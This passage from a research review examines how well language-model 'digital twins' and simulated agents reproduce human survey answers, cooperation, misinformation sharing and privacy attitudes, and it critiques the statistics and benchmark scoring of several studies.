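The researchers also used LIWC, a program that calculates the percentage of words in various categories, so message length affects the results much less. The models used fewer words of disagreement and negation than people did, which is better evidence that simulated groups avoid conflict. The models also used more words about reasoning, achievement, power and reward, while people used more informal and emotional language. The simulated conversations were therefore more positive than human ones but less emotional.

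Bian and colleagues tested whether larger groups strengthen these tendencies by running chats with 2 to 32 agents on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. The tone became more positive as groups grew beyond five agents. Messages from different agents became less alike as the group grew from two to four, then more alike in larger groups. The researchers suggest that politeness builds up because each agent replies to messages that are already agreeable. This explanation is plausible, but they tested group size on only one model. The human chats all had two participants, so they don't show whether people would also be more polite in larger groups.

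A speaker can sound friendly without being optimistic. Someone who says "I'd be glad to help you prepare for the flood" still expects a flood. Bian and colleagues warn that a simulation of panic buying might wrongly show everyone staying calm. They can't test this with their own simulated chats, because the agents had nothing to compete for and no shared decision to make.

### Cooperation in simulated societies

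Games are a better test of whether simulated people act on their trust in others. In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that models were more inclined to cooperate than people and formed a more homogeneous society. Their group games included the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only if both pursue it, but either can catch a hare alone.

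Suppose the stag is worth 4 to each hunter and a hare is worth 2. Pursuing the stag is the better choice if the other hunter is more than 50% likely to do the same. A hunter who expects the other to cooperate will therefore pursue the stag, so cooperation in this game can be a sign of optimism. Zhou and colleagues also count it as rational, because they score the group games by how much the players earn.

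They instead count the selfish choice as rational in their public goods games and in prisoner's dilemmas with one round or a fixed number of rounds. A high overall rationality score therefore doesn't show whether a model would be generous or selfish.

Zhou and colleagues build the players in their strategic games from a single model. If they did the same in the group games, that would help explain both the cooperation and the homogeneity. In the minimum-effort game, another of the group games, everyone's earnings depend on whoever tries least, and any effort beyond that is wasted. If four people each independently make a full effort 90% of the time, all four do so together only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Four agents that always make the same choice would never waste effort, whether or not they trusted each other.

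The result may also not apply to current models. Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek and two models from 2023, Llama 2 and Vicuna. In Affonso's newer comparison, cooperation varied so widely between models that a simulated society could be much less cooperative than a real one.

### Polls that show other errors

Tests on political opinion do not show a general lean towards optimism. In June 2025 the survey company Verasight polled 1,500 American adults, then gave several language models the same people's demographic and political details and had the models answer for them. According to FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), the models' estimates of President Trump's approval and of voting intentions for Congress were wrong by 4 to 23 percentage points. Even the best model overstated disapproval of Trump.

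That model rated the president less favourably than the public did, but disapproval of one president is weak evidence of how a respondent views people in general. A liberal lean would produce the same error as pessimism about leaders, and only a similar test under a Democratic president could distinguish the two. The models also almost never answered "don't know", whereas about 3% of people did. This can't explain the whole error, because counting all of those people as "disapprove" would add only about three points.

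Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes tests of a system called THESEUS. The system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval, but was off by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Using 5,000 agents instead of 500 reduced the error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. If the error had been random, ten times as many agents would have cut it to about 2.2 points.

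THESEUS also pulled every group's answers towards an even split. Its errors were 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, but only 6.6 for the public as a whole, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. A simulation can therefore look fairly accurate overall while misrepresenting both parties.

The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation, says earlier studies found that AI estimates stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones, and understate disagreement. Its own test of digital twins produced similar results. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the simulated surveys estimated the public mood poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a chapter of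 the same report, adds that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Pew and Verasight both survey real people, so they have a stake in the comparison, but academic studies have found many of the same faults.

When nearly everyone seems to give the same answer, the result is the opposite of an even split. But it can look like optimism on one question and pessimism on another, as a pull towards the middle can. The percentages in this invented example are the shares who agree with each statement.

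| | "Most people can be trusted" | "My neighbours would help me in an emergency" |
|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | 80% |
| Simulation that exaggerates the majority view | 15% | 95% |
| Simulation that pulls answers towards an even split | 42% | 65% |
| Simulation that leans towards optimism | 50% | 90% |

Only the optimistic simulation is more favourable than people on both questions. Most Americans tell pollsters that "you can't be too careful" in dealing with people. If the mega-study's participants felt the same, a pull towards the middle could explain why their twins were more trusting, but exaggeration of the majority view could not, because it would have made the twins less trusting.

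### How much social desirability explains

Social desirability probably caused several of these results. Peng and colleagues report that the twins seemed more likely to give the socially desirable answer. This could also explain why the twins' answers correlated less with people's on questions that had such an answer. If nearly every twin offers to pay more tax for other people's healthcare, the twins' answers don't show which people are willing to.

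People also overstate their generosity in surveys. A health ministry that used digital twins to predict support for a new tax might therefore overestimate that support, because the twins' optimism could add to the bias in the survey answers.

Bian and colleagues think post-training makes the models agreeable. They examined PRISM and UltraFeedback, two collections of rated model responses like those developers use in post-training. In both, the preferred responses were more positive in tone and closer in meaning to the prompt than the others. The researchers connect the closeness in meaning with the repetitive chats. That connection is weaker, because answering a question is different from repeating what a companion just said. UltraFeedback is also poor evidence of what people like, since GPT-4 rated its responses.

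The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. The reasoning models also went through post-training but sounded less positive than the others, which complicates the explanation that post-training causes the positive tone. If it does, its effect must depend on which kinds of answers it rewards.

Social desirability is a good explanation for the twins' willingness to pay taxes, and it probably contributes to their trust in others and to the politeness of simulated chats. It doesn't readily explain why twins marked down human ideas, or why models overstated disapproval of a president. Okada and colleagues' method of pairing equally desirable statements could measure how much social desirability contributes. If the twins' extra trust disappeared with this method, social desirability would be the main cause, but if it remained, that would be stronger evidence of real optimism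 about people.

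## Survey and experimental evidence on sharing misinformation

People often share stories they don't believe. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, cite a study in which people shared 16% of headlines despite judging them inaccurate. People may do this to amuse their friends or show which side they are on. Simulated respondents have no real audience, so if they are hyper-rational, this will probably cause errors in forecasts of what people will share.

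### Why people share false news

*Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* describes two competing explanations for why people share misinformation. In the inattention account, people would prefer to share true stories but don't stop to ask whether a story is true. In the other, people know a story is false and share it anyway, for example to provoke others. The paper explains that a reminder to think about accuracy can distinguish between them, because it should help only people who had not been paying attention.

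An accuracy prompt usually asks people to rate the accuracy of an unrelated headline before they decide what to share. The psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported in 2021 that such prompts made people share relatively less false political news. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* reports an experiment on Covid-19 news in which a single such question nearly tripled how well people distinguished true headlines from false ones when deciding what to share. *I Think This News Is Accurate* concludes from the literature that most prompts reduce the intention to share false news without affecting real news. *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* points out that preventing a share also protects other people, since seeing misinformation can make them more likely to believe it later.

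A simplified formula shows when a prompt should work:

appeal of sharing = amusement + attention × importance × accuracy

Here accuracy is +1 for a true story and −1 for a false one, attention is how much the person is thinking about accuracy, and importance is how much accuracy matters to them for this kind of story. If a true and a false story are equally amusing, the difference in their appeal is 2 × attention × importance. A prompt raises attention, but if people don't care whether a funny story is true, importance is close to zero and the prompt will do little to make them prefer the true one.

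### An accuracy prompt given to people and their twins

In sub-study 1 of the Columbia mega-study, Peng and colleagues tested accuracy prompts on entertainment news. They showed 16 headlines to 1,003 people and their digital twins and asked them to rate how likely they were to share each one, from 1 to 6. Eight headlines, including one about Spotify playlists for dogs left at home, were true and came with trustworthy sources such as the BBC. The other eight were false and came with less trustworthy sources such as *The National Enquirer*.

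The researchers randomly assigned each person, along with the matching twin, to one of four groups. The control group went straight to the headlines. The second group began by rating how funny another headline was, to check whether answering any preliminary question affected sharing. The third began by rating the accuracy of other headlines, and the fourth began by saying whether they agreed that it is important to share only accurate and unbiased content.

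One analysis counted answers in the upper half of the scale as "likely to share" and included only respondents who said they would consider sharing such news. The percentages below are calculated from its estimates.

| Preliminary question | People, false headlines | People, true headlines | Twins, false headlines | Twins, true headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 44% | 53% | 52% |
| Rate the accuracy of other headlines | 44% | 44% | 46% | 59% |
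| Is it important to share only accurate content? | 39% | 39% | 43% | 54% |

(The twins' figures in the last row assume that one published estimate is missing its minus sign, as its negative test statistic implies.)

The researchers' main result is an interaction, which measures how much a prompt changes the gap in sharing between true and false headlines. Without a prompt, twins were one percentage point less likely to share true headlines than false ones. After rating accuracy, they were 13 points more likely to share the true ones, a change of 14 points, or an interaction of 0.14. The question about importance gave an interaction of 0.12. Among people, both interactions were about 0.01, too small to distinguish from zero.

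For people, the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy rating runs from −0.05 to 0.06, which does not rule out an improvement of up to six percentage points. The interval for twins runs from 0.08 to 0.20, so the twins clearly responded more. They also responded more in an analysis of all respondents on the full six-point scale, where the two prompts widened the twins' gap by 0.61 and 0.44 points, compared with 0.05 and 0.03 for people.

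The experiment doesn't show that accuracy prompts fail in general. Peng and colleagues plausibly suggest that amusement outweighed accuracy for these headlines, but they didn't give political headlines to the same panel. We therefore don't know whether the headlines' subject made the difference, and the twins might have predicted people's response to political news correctly.

### Why the twins responded

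Peng and colleagues suggest that the twins favour accuracy because entertaining content doesn't appeal to them. They describe the twins as "idealized rational agents" that show how people should behave if their only goal were to share accurate information. But a respondent with that goal would prefer true headlines even without a reminder, and the twins in the control group did not.

The twins instead behaved as the inattention account says people do. In the formula's terms, they acted as if accuracy mattered to them but they paid no attention to it until a question raised the subject. This result, like the one for organ donation defaults, fits leakage better than hyper-rationality.

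Another possibility is that a model simply uses whatever its prompt mentions. But the twins' prompt contained the survey without the person's answers, and the control group's survey included questions about accuracy after the headlines. Those questions did not make the control twins more discerning, so if this explanation is right, the order of the questions must matter. A better test would use a reminder that no researcher has yet published on.

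The twins were also more willing than people to share both kinds of headlines, by about 0.3 points on the six-point scale in the control group. Under-dispersion explains this better than caution about misinformation, which would have made the twins less willing to share. Many people chose the bottom of the scale, while the twins' answers clustered around the middle.

Fewer twins than people said yes when asked directly whether they would ever consider sharing such news, even though the twins were more willing to share when rating particular headlines. The table includes only those who said yes, 604 people and 451 twins. The two groups are therefore not exact matches, although the researchers report that including everyone did not change the results.

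### Sources, likes and headlines

Sub-study 11 examined what makes an article worth sharing. Three hundred people and their twins each rated 18 articles on a scale from 1 to 7. The articles varied in headline, source, type of content, political lean and number of likes, and the researchers estimated how much each feature raised each respondent's ratings.

Peng and colleagues report that a trustworthy source (BBC News or PBS News) beat a less trustworthy one (Reddit or Quora) in 69% of comparisons for twins and 46% for people. They conclude that twins are sensitive to trustworthiness, while people do not distinguish between the sources.

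On average, though, a trustworthy source raised ratings by almost the same amount in both groups, 0.19 points for people and 0.20 for twins. The percentages count only cases in which the trustworthy source scored strictly higher, so someone who would never share any of the articles, and rates them all 1, counts as having no preference for the BBC over Reddit. The safer conclusion is that the preference was more widespread among twins, which could be another result of under-dispersion, and not that it was stronger.

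The twins differed more clearly from people in their response to likes. Having 2,000 likes instead of 20 raised the twins' ratings by 0.98 points, compared with 0.12 for people. Yet when asked, the twins called likes the least important of the five features and nearly useless for judging accuracy, so concern for accuracy cannot explain the effect. As Peng and colleagues point out, earlier research describes likes as social approval that encourages sharing, so the twins' behavior again matched the literature more closely than people's did.

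The choice of headline affected the twins' responses less than people's. The difference between a respondent's most and least favoured headline averaged 1.90 points for people and 1.18 for twins. A publisher that relied on the twins would put too little effort into headlines and expect too much from displaying high like counts. The twins also rated liberal-leaning articles 0.29 points higher than conservative ones, while people rated them 0.07 points lower.

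### Belief and sharing in three surveys

Choi and colleagues tested whether simulated respondents reproduce the relationship between believing a false claim and being willing to share it. They used three online surveys: 486 Americans answered questions about public health, 377 Americans about climate change, and 708 South Koreans about the politics of the Covid-19 pandemic. One false claim was "Vaccinated individuals emit Bluetooth signals", and another was that one eruption of Mount Etna releases more carbon dioxide than all human activity.

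Each persona described a survey respondent's demographics, attitudes, media habits and personal network. The network section listed the people the respondent discussed such matters with, gave details such as their age, political views or closeness to the respondent, and described how well they knew one another. The researchers ran 13 model configurations, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3, Grok 4.1 Fast and Olmo 3.1, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

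The model answered the questions about belief and sharing in separate calls, so neither prompt included its answer to the other question. Its two answers still agreed much more closely than people's did.

| | Public health | Climate change | Pandemic politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between belief and sharing, people | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Correlation between belief and sharing, simulated | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
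| Variation in sharing explained by the profile, people | 19% | 21% | 4% |
| Variation in sharing explained by the profile, simulated | 86% | 75% | 58% |

In the climate survey, about 59% of people agreed with a claim that the Paris climate treaty is useless, but only 24% said they were likely to share it. Despite this gap, the correlation between belief and sharing could still be high if the people likely to share the claim believed it more strongly than everyone else. The low human correlations mean that the most convinced people are often not the most likely to share, and the simulations mostly did not reproduce this pattern.

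Explained variance is the share of the differences between respondents that a statistical model can predict from their profiles. Choi and colleagues fitted the statistical model to part of each data set and tested it on the rest. Profiles explained little of the variance in sharing among people but a great deal among simulated respondents. The results for belief were similar. Profiles explained 7% to 23% of the variance for people and 74% to 83% for simulated respondents.

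This makes misinformation look like a problem that platforms could solve by targeting the right users. An explained variance of 86% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.93 between predicted and actual willingness to share, while 19% corresponds to about 0.44. A health agency that used the simulation to choose whom to warn would miss many of the likely sharers, despite expecting to reach nearly all of them, and would warn many people who had no intention of sharing anything.

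Part of the inflation may come from the analysis. Choi and colleagues averaged the answers of all 13 configurations before calculating these figures, which reduces random variation. If half of the variation in one configuration's answers were random, a profile could explain at most 50% of it. Averaging 13 such sets of answers would raise the limit to 93% (13 ÷ 14), even though no single configuration had become more predictable. Choi and colleagues do not give the explained variance for each configuration, so it is hard to know how predictable one model's answers would be.

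Human answers also contain random error, which lowers the measured correlations between belief and sharing. If both scores had a reliability of 0.7, meaning 30% of their variation was error, the corrected human correlations would be 0.87, 0.60 and 0.49. The simulated correlation would then be only slightly too high for public health, but still much too high for the other two subjects.

The simulations predicted individual answers weakly. With the original prompt, the averaged simulated answers correlated with people's own at 0.24 to 0.32 for belief. For sharing, the correlations were 0.28 in the health survey, 0.15 in the climate survey and 0.02 in the South Korean survey. Simulated sharing in South Korea followed a clear pattern, but that pattern was almost unrelated to which real respondents were willing to share.

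### Why the simulations ignored personal networks

To find out which parts of the profile mattered, Choi and colleagues removed one part at a time from the statistical model and measured how much less variance the model explained. In the human data, attitudes and personal networks mattered in all three surveys. In the simulated data, attitudes and media habits mattered most, and removing the network information made little or no difference. Neither moving the network section from the beginning of the prompt to the end nor replacing its details with summary scores changed this.

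The researchers then looked for the cause in more than 42,000 written chains of reasoning. Three language models identified the facts each chain relied on, and the researchers kept only those that all three selected. The reasoning mostly cited attitudes and habits, such as trust in science, political leaning and social media use, and seldom mentioned the respondent's contacts. This evidence is imperfect because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what determined its answer.

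Choi and colleagues also searched Olmo's public training data and found 187 passages that linked misinformation with one of the facts in the profiles. These passages often mentioned trust in science, social media use or health literacy, and frequently stated whether the trait made people more or less susceptible. A model that learned from such text could treat a modest statistical tendency as a rule. The search was small and covered only one developer's data, and they do not claim that it establishes a cause.

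Network information may also be harder for a model to use. It can go directly from "distrusts scientists" to "believes the claim", but to use a list of contacts it has to combine several people's views and relationships. Either way, the simulated respondents were too consistent, since they seemed to derive belief and sharing from the same few attitudes, whereas a person might share a claim to tease a sceptical brother.

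### Studies that report success

Ma, Deng and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Simulated Misinformation Susceptibility (SMISTS)*. They wanted a cheaper way to develop psychological inoculation, which prepares people to resist misinformation before they encounter it. GPT-3.5 wrote 160 life stories, each based on one given fact about the person, such as being elderly or distrusting scientists. GPT-4 then played the person in each story and answered questions about belief and sharing.

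The researchers compared their simulated results for Covid-19 with those of a 2020 study of real people. Six of the seven traits affected belief in false claims in the same direction in both. For example, older respondents were less likely to believe the claims, with an estimated effect of −0.30 in the simulation and −0.21 among people. The exception was education, which had a small effect in both.

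Ma and colleagues also ran a stronger test with claims that fact-checkers had investigated less than a week before 200 real people answered the same questions. GPT-4 could not have learned the verdicts in training. The simulated respondents believed these claims more than older ones, and their average scores were close to those of the real people. They think that GPT-4 relied more on the life stories when it did not know the facts. If so, the excess knowledge behind some hyper-rational answers matters less for new rumours. But the new claims may also have been more believable than the old ones.

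Education was again the main mismatch. More educated people were more likely to believe the new claims, but in the simulation education had little effect or the opposite effect. Ma and colleagues suggest that this is because more than two-thirds of their human participants had a degree. But a narrow range of education would normally weaken a relationship, and would not by itself reverse it. The simulation may instead reflect the common assumption that education protects people from misinformation.

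The simulated respondents sometimes reported believing claims that they were unwilling to share. Those who distrusted scientists gave false claims about the war in Ukraine an average belief score of 5.30 out of 7 but a sharing score of only 2.20. This is consistent with Choi and colleagues' findings, because belief and sharing scores can be very closely correlated even when the average sharing score is low.

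Agreement with earlier research is also an easy test to pass because, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, earlier studies conflict on the effects of age, education and politics, so many different results would match at least one of them. Some of the published figures need checking, since the variance statistics for genetically modified food and for climate change are identical in every row.

A newer system, *Belief-Sim* (Borah, Khan and colleagues, 2026), uses beliefs more directly, through profiles of the beliefs typical of demographic groups. Its best reported alignment with the groups' susceptibility to misinformation was 92%. This shows that information about beliefs can help a model predict who believes false claims, but Choi and colleagues' models already gave too much weight to that kind of information.

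Neither study tested whether a simulation can predict the effect of an intervention. Ma and colleagues say that researchers still need human experiments to confirm that a measure against misinformation works. A simulation could identify the most gullible groups and still be wrong about what would change their behaviour.

### Testing a measure on simulated users

Researchers already use simulated platforms to compare measures against misinformation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simulation in which labelling posts with accuracy scores and blocking certain influencers worked well, while encouraging comments did not. In such studies, researchers change the platform and measure the overall effect across many runs. If the simulated users respond too strongly to any mention of accuracy, more runs would not correct the error.

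A platform might consider asking users to rate a headline's accuracy before they share entertainment news. If it expects a million decisions about false stories and a million about true ones, and everyone who is "likely to share" does so, the percentages from sub-study 1 give these results.

| | False stories shared | True stories shared | False stories as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
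| Twins, without the prompt | 530,000 | 520,000 | 50% |
| Twins, with the prompt | 460,000 | 590,000 | 44% |
| People, without the prompt | 450,000 | 440,000 | 51% |
| People, with the prompt | 440,000 | 440,000 | 50% |

The simulation predicts 70,000 fewer false shares and 70,000 more true ones, so the platform would expect better content with no loss of activity. Among people, the estimated reduction in false shares is 10,000, which could easily be due to chance. A platform that relied on the simulation would adopt a measure that interrupts its users and does little or nothing to improve what they share. It might also put off a measure that works, because it believed it had dealt with the problem.

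The simulation could also lead the platform to pick the wrong prompt. The twins became slightly more discerning after rating accuracy than after answering the importance question. Among people, only the importance question seems to have had any effect, and it reduced sharing of true and false headlines about equally. A platform that mainly wanted to reduce the spread of false stories might accept less sharing of true ones, but it would not learn about this effect from the twins.

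Without a prompt, both people and twins shared false headlines at nearly the same rate as true ones, so a check against current behaviour would have made the twins appear to reproduce people's lack of discernment almost perfectly. The difference emerged only when both groups received the prompt, and by then the researchers had already run the experiment on real people.

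## Replications of privacy and security studies

Many people say they worry about their privacy but give websites their data when asked. Researchers call this gap between stated attitudes and behaviour the privacy paradox. It makes privacy hard to simulate, because a model may predict what a worried person would sensibly do rather than what that person actually does.

People rarely give privacy their full attention. They are usually trying to do something else, such as buy batteries or join a service, and the harm from disclosing data is uncertain and often distant. Small cues can therefore change their decisions. In a field experiment reported in *What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013), people valued their data very differently depending on whether they considered how much money they would accept to disclose private information or how much they would pay to protect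 information that was otherwise public. A consistent person would give roughly the same value in both cases.

### How people and their twins feel about online advertising

In sub-study 14 of the Columbia mega-study, Peng and colleagues described one of six advertising practices to each of about 1,200 people and asked how much it violated their privacy, on a scale where 1 meant "not at all". Each person's digital twin answered the same question. Two of the practices use privacy-enhancing technologies, which choose ads based on a person's browsing history while keeping that history on the person's device.

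| Advertising practice | People's average | Twins' average |
|---|---|---|
| No ads and no tracking | 1.74 | 1.00 |
| Untargeted ads, no tracking | 2.13 | 1.00 |
| Ads matched to the current website only | 2.66 | 1.00 |
| Ads for a group of similar users, data stays on the device | 4.67 | 2.71 |
| Ads for the individual, data stays on the device | 4.46 | 2.82 |
| Ads for the individual, with tracking across websites | 5.47 | 4.60 |

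The twins ranked the practices much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.88. The correlation is below 1 because the twins did not distinguish between the first three practices and reversed the order of the two that keep data on the device. The reversal hardly matters, since the human averages for those two are too close to rank reliably.

The twins rated themselves as feeling less violated than people did for every practice. Judging from the published confidence intervals, the gaps were between 0.5 and 1.2 human standard deviations, compared with an average of 0.35 across the whole mega-study. The twins' ratings also gave almost no indication of which people were most concerned. All 604 twins that rated the first three practices answered 1, and for the other three the correlations between twins and their human counterparts were 0.01, −0.07 and 0.09.

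A correct ranking can still lead to a bad decision if the size of the differences is wrong. People rated two versions of a privacy-enhancing technology 0.8 and 1.0 points less intrusive than tracking across websites, while the twins rated them 1.9 and 1.8 points less intrusive. An advertiser who used the twins to estimate how much the technology would reassure its users would expect about twice the real benefit.

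Peng and colleagues take this result as evidence that twins are "pro-technology". For the first three practices, hyper-rationality explains it at least as well. Nobody in those scenarios uses the person's browsing history, so "not at all" is a reasonable literal answer, and people may have been reacting to advertising in general. Careless human answers could also have widened the gap, because when someone's true answer is the lowest on the scale, a mistake can only raise the average.

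Neither explanation works well for tracking across websites, where the data does leave the device and the twins were still 0.87 points less concerned. Social desirability would have made the twins more concerned. A more relaxed view of technology is the most natural explanation, though the evidence for it is one question about one practice.

### The design and results of SP-ABCBench

Sub-study 14 measured feelings, which may not predict actions. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, examined both feelings and actions with SP-ABCBench, a set of 30 tests based on 15 studies of people. Four tests compare simulated and published answers to questionnaires about security and privacy. Eleven concern behaviour, such as whether people disclose more on a casual web page than on a formal one. The other fifteen concern how answers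 relate to each other (coherence), such as whether people who worry more about privacy also see more risk in disclosing data.

The researchers matched each simulated sample to the original study in size and, where they could, in demographics. They scored each test from 0 to 100. The twelve models' average scores across all the tests ranged from 50.4 (GPT-4.1) to 63.6 (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite).

Li and colleagues call this moderate alignment, but the scoring is lenient. Attitude scores are calculated as 100 × (1 − |d| ÷ 2), with a minimum of zero, where d is the gap between the simulated and published averages in standard deviations. The average attitude score of 65.9 corresponds to a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. This is roughly twice the average gap in the mega-study, although the comparison is approximate because Li and colleagues use a standard deviation pooled from both groups.

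Newer and larger models did not reliably score higher. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 61.0, more than ten points above the full GPT-4.1. GPT-5 scored slightly lower with medium reasoning (59.1) than with minimal reasoning (60.0), though the GPT-5 models averaged about three points more than the GPT-4.1 models. Li and colleagues suggest that more capable models are worse at imitating hasty, imperfect decisions, which would be a form of hyper-rationality.

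The evidence for this explanation is weak. Scores on individual tests had a standard deviation of 27 points, so a model's average over 30 tests has a standard error of about five points. The researchers did not test the differences for statistical significance, because running the models more often could have made almost any difference significant. But more runs would not remove the uncertainty from using only 30 tests, and a different choice of tests could have reordered many of the models.

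### Four ways to write the persona

The simplest type of persona in SP-ABCBench gave a respondent's sex, age, education and income. For the second, a model expanded these facts into a short biography. The third added the person's general attitude to security and privacy, and the fourth added traits related to the test.

All four types of persona had similar overall averages, between 58.7 and 59.5, but they did well on different tests. Personas with general privacy attitudes did best on the attitude tests, averaging 71.9, while those written for the particular test did worst, averaging 54.5. One question asked whether respondents shred or burn personal documents before disposing of them. With test-specific personas, 754 of 759 simulated respondents chose the highest answer. With general privacy attitudes, 461 did, and 125 mentioned practical obstacles such as not owning a shredder.

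The test-specific personas did slightly better on behaviour, averaging 58.6 compared with 56.7 for demographic facts alone. None of 100 simulated respondents with these personas gave their real details on a sign-up page without a link to a privacy policy, but 79 did when the page had the link. Almost all respondents with general privacy attitudes gave false details on both pages.

Li and colleagues consider the first pattern a close match to the published effect. But the model that wrote the test-specific personas had information about each scenario, so it could have written the expected behaviour into them. One of their sample personas accepts app permissions quickly when an app seems useful, even if the request seems excessive. A simulation that relies on expected behaviour being written into its personas won't help a company whose question has no published answer.

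### The control paradox and the gift card

Laura Brandimarte and colleagues discovered the control paradox in an experiment on sensitive survey questions, reported in *Misplaced Confidences*. People revealed more when they had explicit control over which of their answers would be published. This suggests that a feeling of control can make people less careful.

In the SP-ABCBench version, the simulated respondent takes an anonymous survey that includes the question "Have you ever fantasized about something you were ashamed of?" The respondent can answer honestly or decline. In the high-control condition, the respondent can also review the answers and choose which to include in the report. Even a careful person has a good reason to answer if they can withdraw the answer later. A simulated respondent could therefore answer more often in this condition without misplaced confidence, so the test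 reveals little about bounded rationality.

The gift card test is better for that purpose. It draws on the field experiment by Acquisti and colleagues, which found an endowment effect, meaning people value something more once they have it. After a survey in a shopping mall, the simulated respondent receives either a $10 card that cannot be linked to their name or a $12 card that can. The researcher then offers to swap it for the other.

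People tend to keep the card they were given. Someone who considered only whether anonymity was worth $2 would end up with the same card whichever one they started with. A hyper-rational simulation would choose this way, so it would miss the effect of the starting card.

### What the behaviour score rewards

To score the gift card test, Li and colleagues divide the share of respondents who keep the anonymous card by the share who give up the trackable card to get it. The other behaviour tests mostly use similar ratios, in which a number above 1 is meant to show that the simulated effect has the same direction as the published one. The paper gives this formula for turning a ratio, r, into a score:

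score = 50 × r, if r is between 0 and 1

score = 50 + 50 × ln(r) ÷ ln(100), if r is between 1 and 100

Any ratio above 100 scores 100. The formula doesn't include the human study's result, so it can't measure how close the simulation came to that result. The invented examples below show how this affects the gift card test.

| Simulated respondents | Keep the anonymous card | Switch to the anonymous card | Ratio | Score |
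|---|---|---|---|---|
| The starting card makes no difference | 30% | 30% | 1 | 50 |
| Many keep the starting card | 50% | 10% | 5 | 67 |
| Same ratio, but few want anonymity | 10% | 2% | 5 | 67 |
| Nearly all keep the starting card | 95% | 1.5% | 63 | 95 |

If real people behaved as in the second row, a perfect simulation would score 67. One that greatly exaggerated the endowment effect would score 95, and one that missed the effect completely would still score 50. The third row would get the same score as the second, even though far fewer respondents want anonymity.

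The paper's appendix gives a different standard for the gift card and several other tests, in which a ratio closer to the published one indicates better alignment. The formula may therefore be a misprint, but the robustness check does not show whether it is. Li and colleagues varied the tolerances for attitudes and coherence and found that the ranking of models stayed much the same, but they did not vary the cap of 100 in the behaviour formula or add the published ratios to it.

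If the formula is correct, the paper's example of a good simulation is doubtful. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 76.1 on the test of casual and formal web pages, which corresponds to disclosing about 11 times as often on the casual page. Li and colleagues illustrate the score with a much smaller effect, in which 70% disclose on the casual page and 50% on the formal one, but that simulation would score only 54.

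The median behaviour score was 51.5, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.15, such as 46% of respondents disclosing in one condition and 40% in the other. At least half of the simulated effects were therefore very small, absent or reversed. Some of the human effects may also have been small, so a score near 50 could represent either a good simulation or a failed one.

The scoring of the control paradox is also inconsistent. The appendix defines the ratio as disclosure with low control divided by disclosure with high control, but a ratio above 1 is described as matching the human result, which was more disclosure with high control. If the researchers calculated the score this way, simulations that reproduced the paradox lost points and those that reversed it gained them. Li and colleagues report that some simulations reversed the effect, but it is unclear whether the simulated respondents'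 choices showed a reversal or the inverted ratio only made it appear so.

### The prompt for bounded rationality

Li and colleagues also tried to make simulated respondents decide more like people. They added a prompt based on bounded rationality and on privacy calculus, a theory in which people weigh the benefits of disclosing data against the risks. In the prompt, they told the model to respond as "someone who weighs everyday trade-offs rather than acting perfectly rational or blindly trusting" and mentioned convenience, effort and the habit of going along with familiar requests.

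Across four models, the prompt raised the average score by 2.6 points. Behaviour scores rose by 3.1 points and coherence scores by 3.4, while attitude scores fell by 1.9. If the printed formula is correct, a gain of 3.1 points on a behaviour test means that a ratio already above 1 grew by about a third. The simulated respondents reacted more strongly to cues, which doesn't necessarily make them more like real people.

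The prompt changed the respondents' explanations more clearly than their choices. In a test that asked respondents to admit to shoplifting, the word "benefit" appeared in 13 of 100 explanations without the prompt and 61 of 100 with it, while the number who chose not to disclose rose from 79 to 90. On a question about motivation to keep accounts safe, the prompt led one persona to lower its answer from 5 out of 5 to 3, citing convenience. Real people tend to give idealistic answers to such questions, so a prompt that makes a simulated respondent more practical can make its stated attitudes less realistic.

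The paper's summary reports scores above 95 on some behaviour tests with this prompt. The printed formula gives such a score only when the ratio is at least 63. Few cues change human behaviour that much, so these scores may reflect the most exaggerated simulations rather than the most accurate ones.

The paper links only one score above 95 to a particular test, a coherence test that compares simulated results with published ones. GPT-5 scored 96.7 for reproducing the relationships between privacy concern, trust, perceived risk and willingness to disclose, and its estimates differed from the published ones by less than 0.02 on average. This is a success, although leakage could have contributed, because the human study dates from 2004 and is well known.

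Data leakage and the age of the studies are problems for the whole benchmark. Li and colleagues chose studies that other researchers had often cited or replicated, so the models may have seen the results in training. The behaviour tests come from a 2015 review, and people may have changed since then.

### Predicting one person's choices

SP-ABCBench compares groups, so it can't measure how well a simulation predicts which people will share their data. *PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested this with 1,000 people from five recent studies of chatbots and AI agents. Nine models answered seven to ten questions for each person. One question was how often the person gives a chatbot personal identifiers such as a name or phone number.

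The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched 40.4% of answers. Most questions had four or five options, and a near miss counted as wrong. The models averaged about 35% with no persona, and adding people's experience with AI and their privacy attitudes raised this only to 38.6%.

Models often matched fewer of a person's answers when given only their attitudes than when given only their experience, which Flemings and Annavaram attribute to the privacy paradox. The difference was small and did not hold for every model. Gemini 3 Flash matched 38.6% of answers with attitudes alone and 39.3% with experience alone, while Gemma 4 did very slightly better with attitudes.

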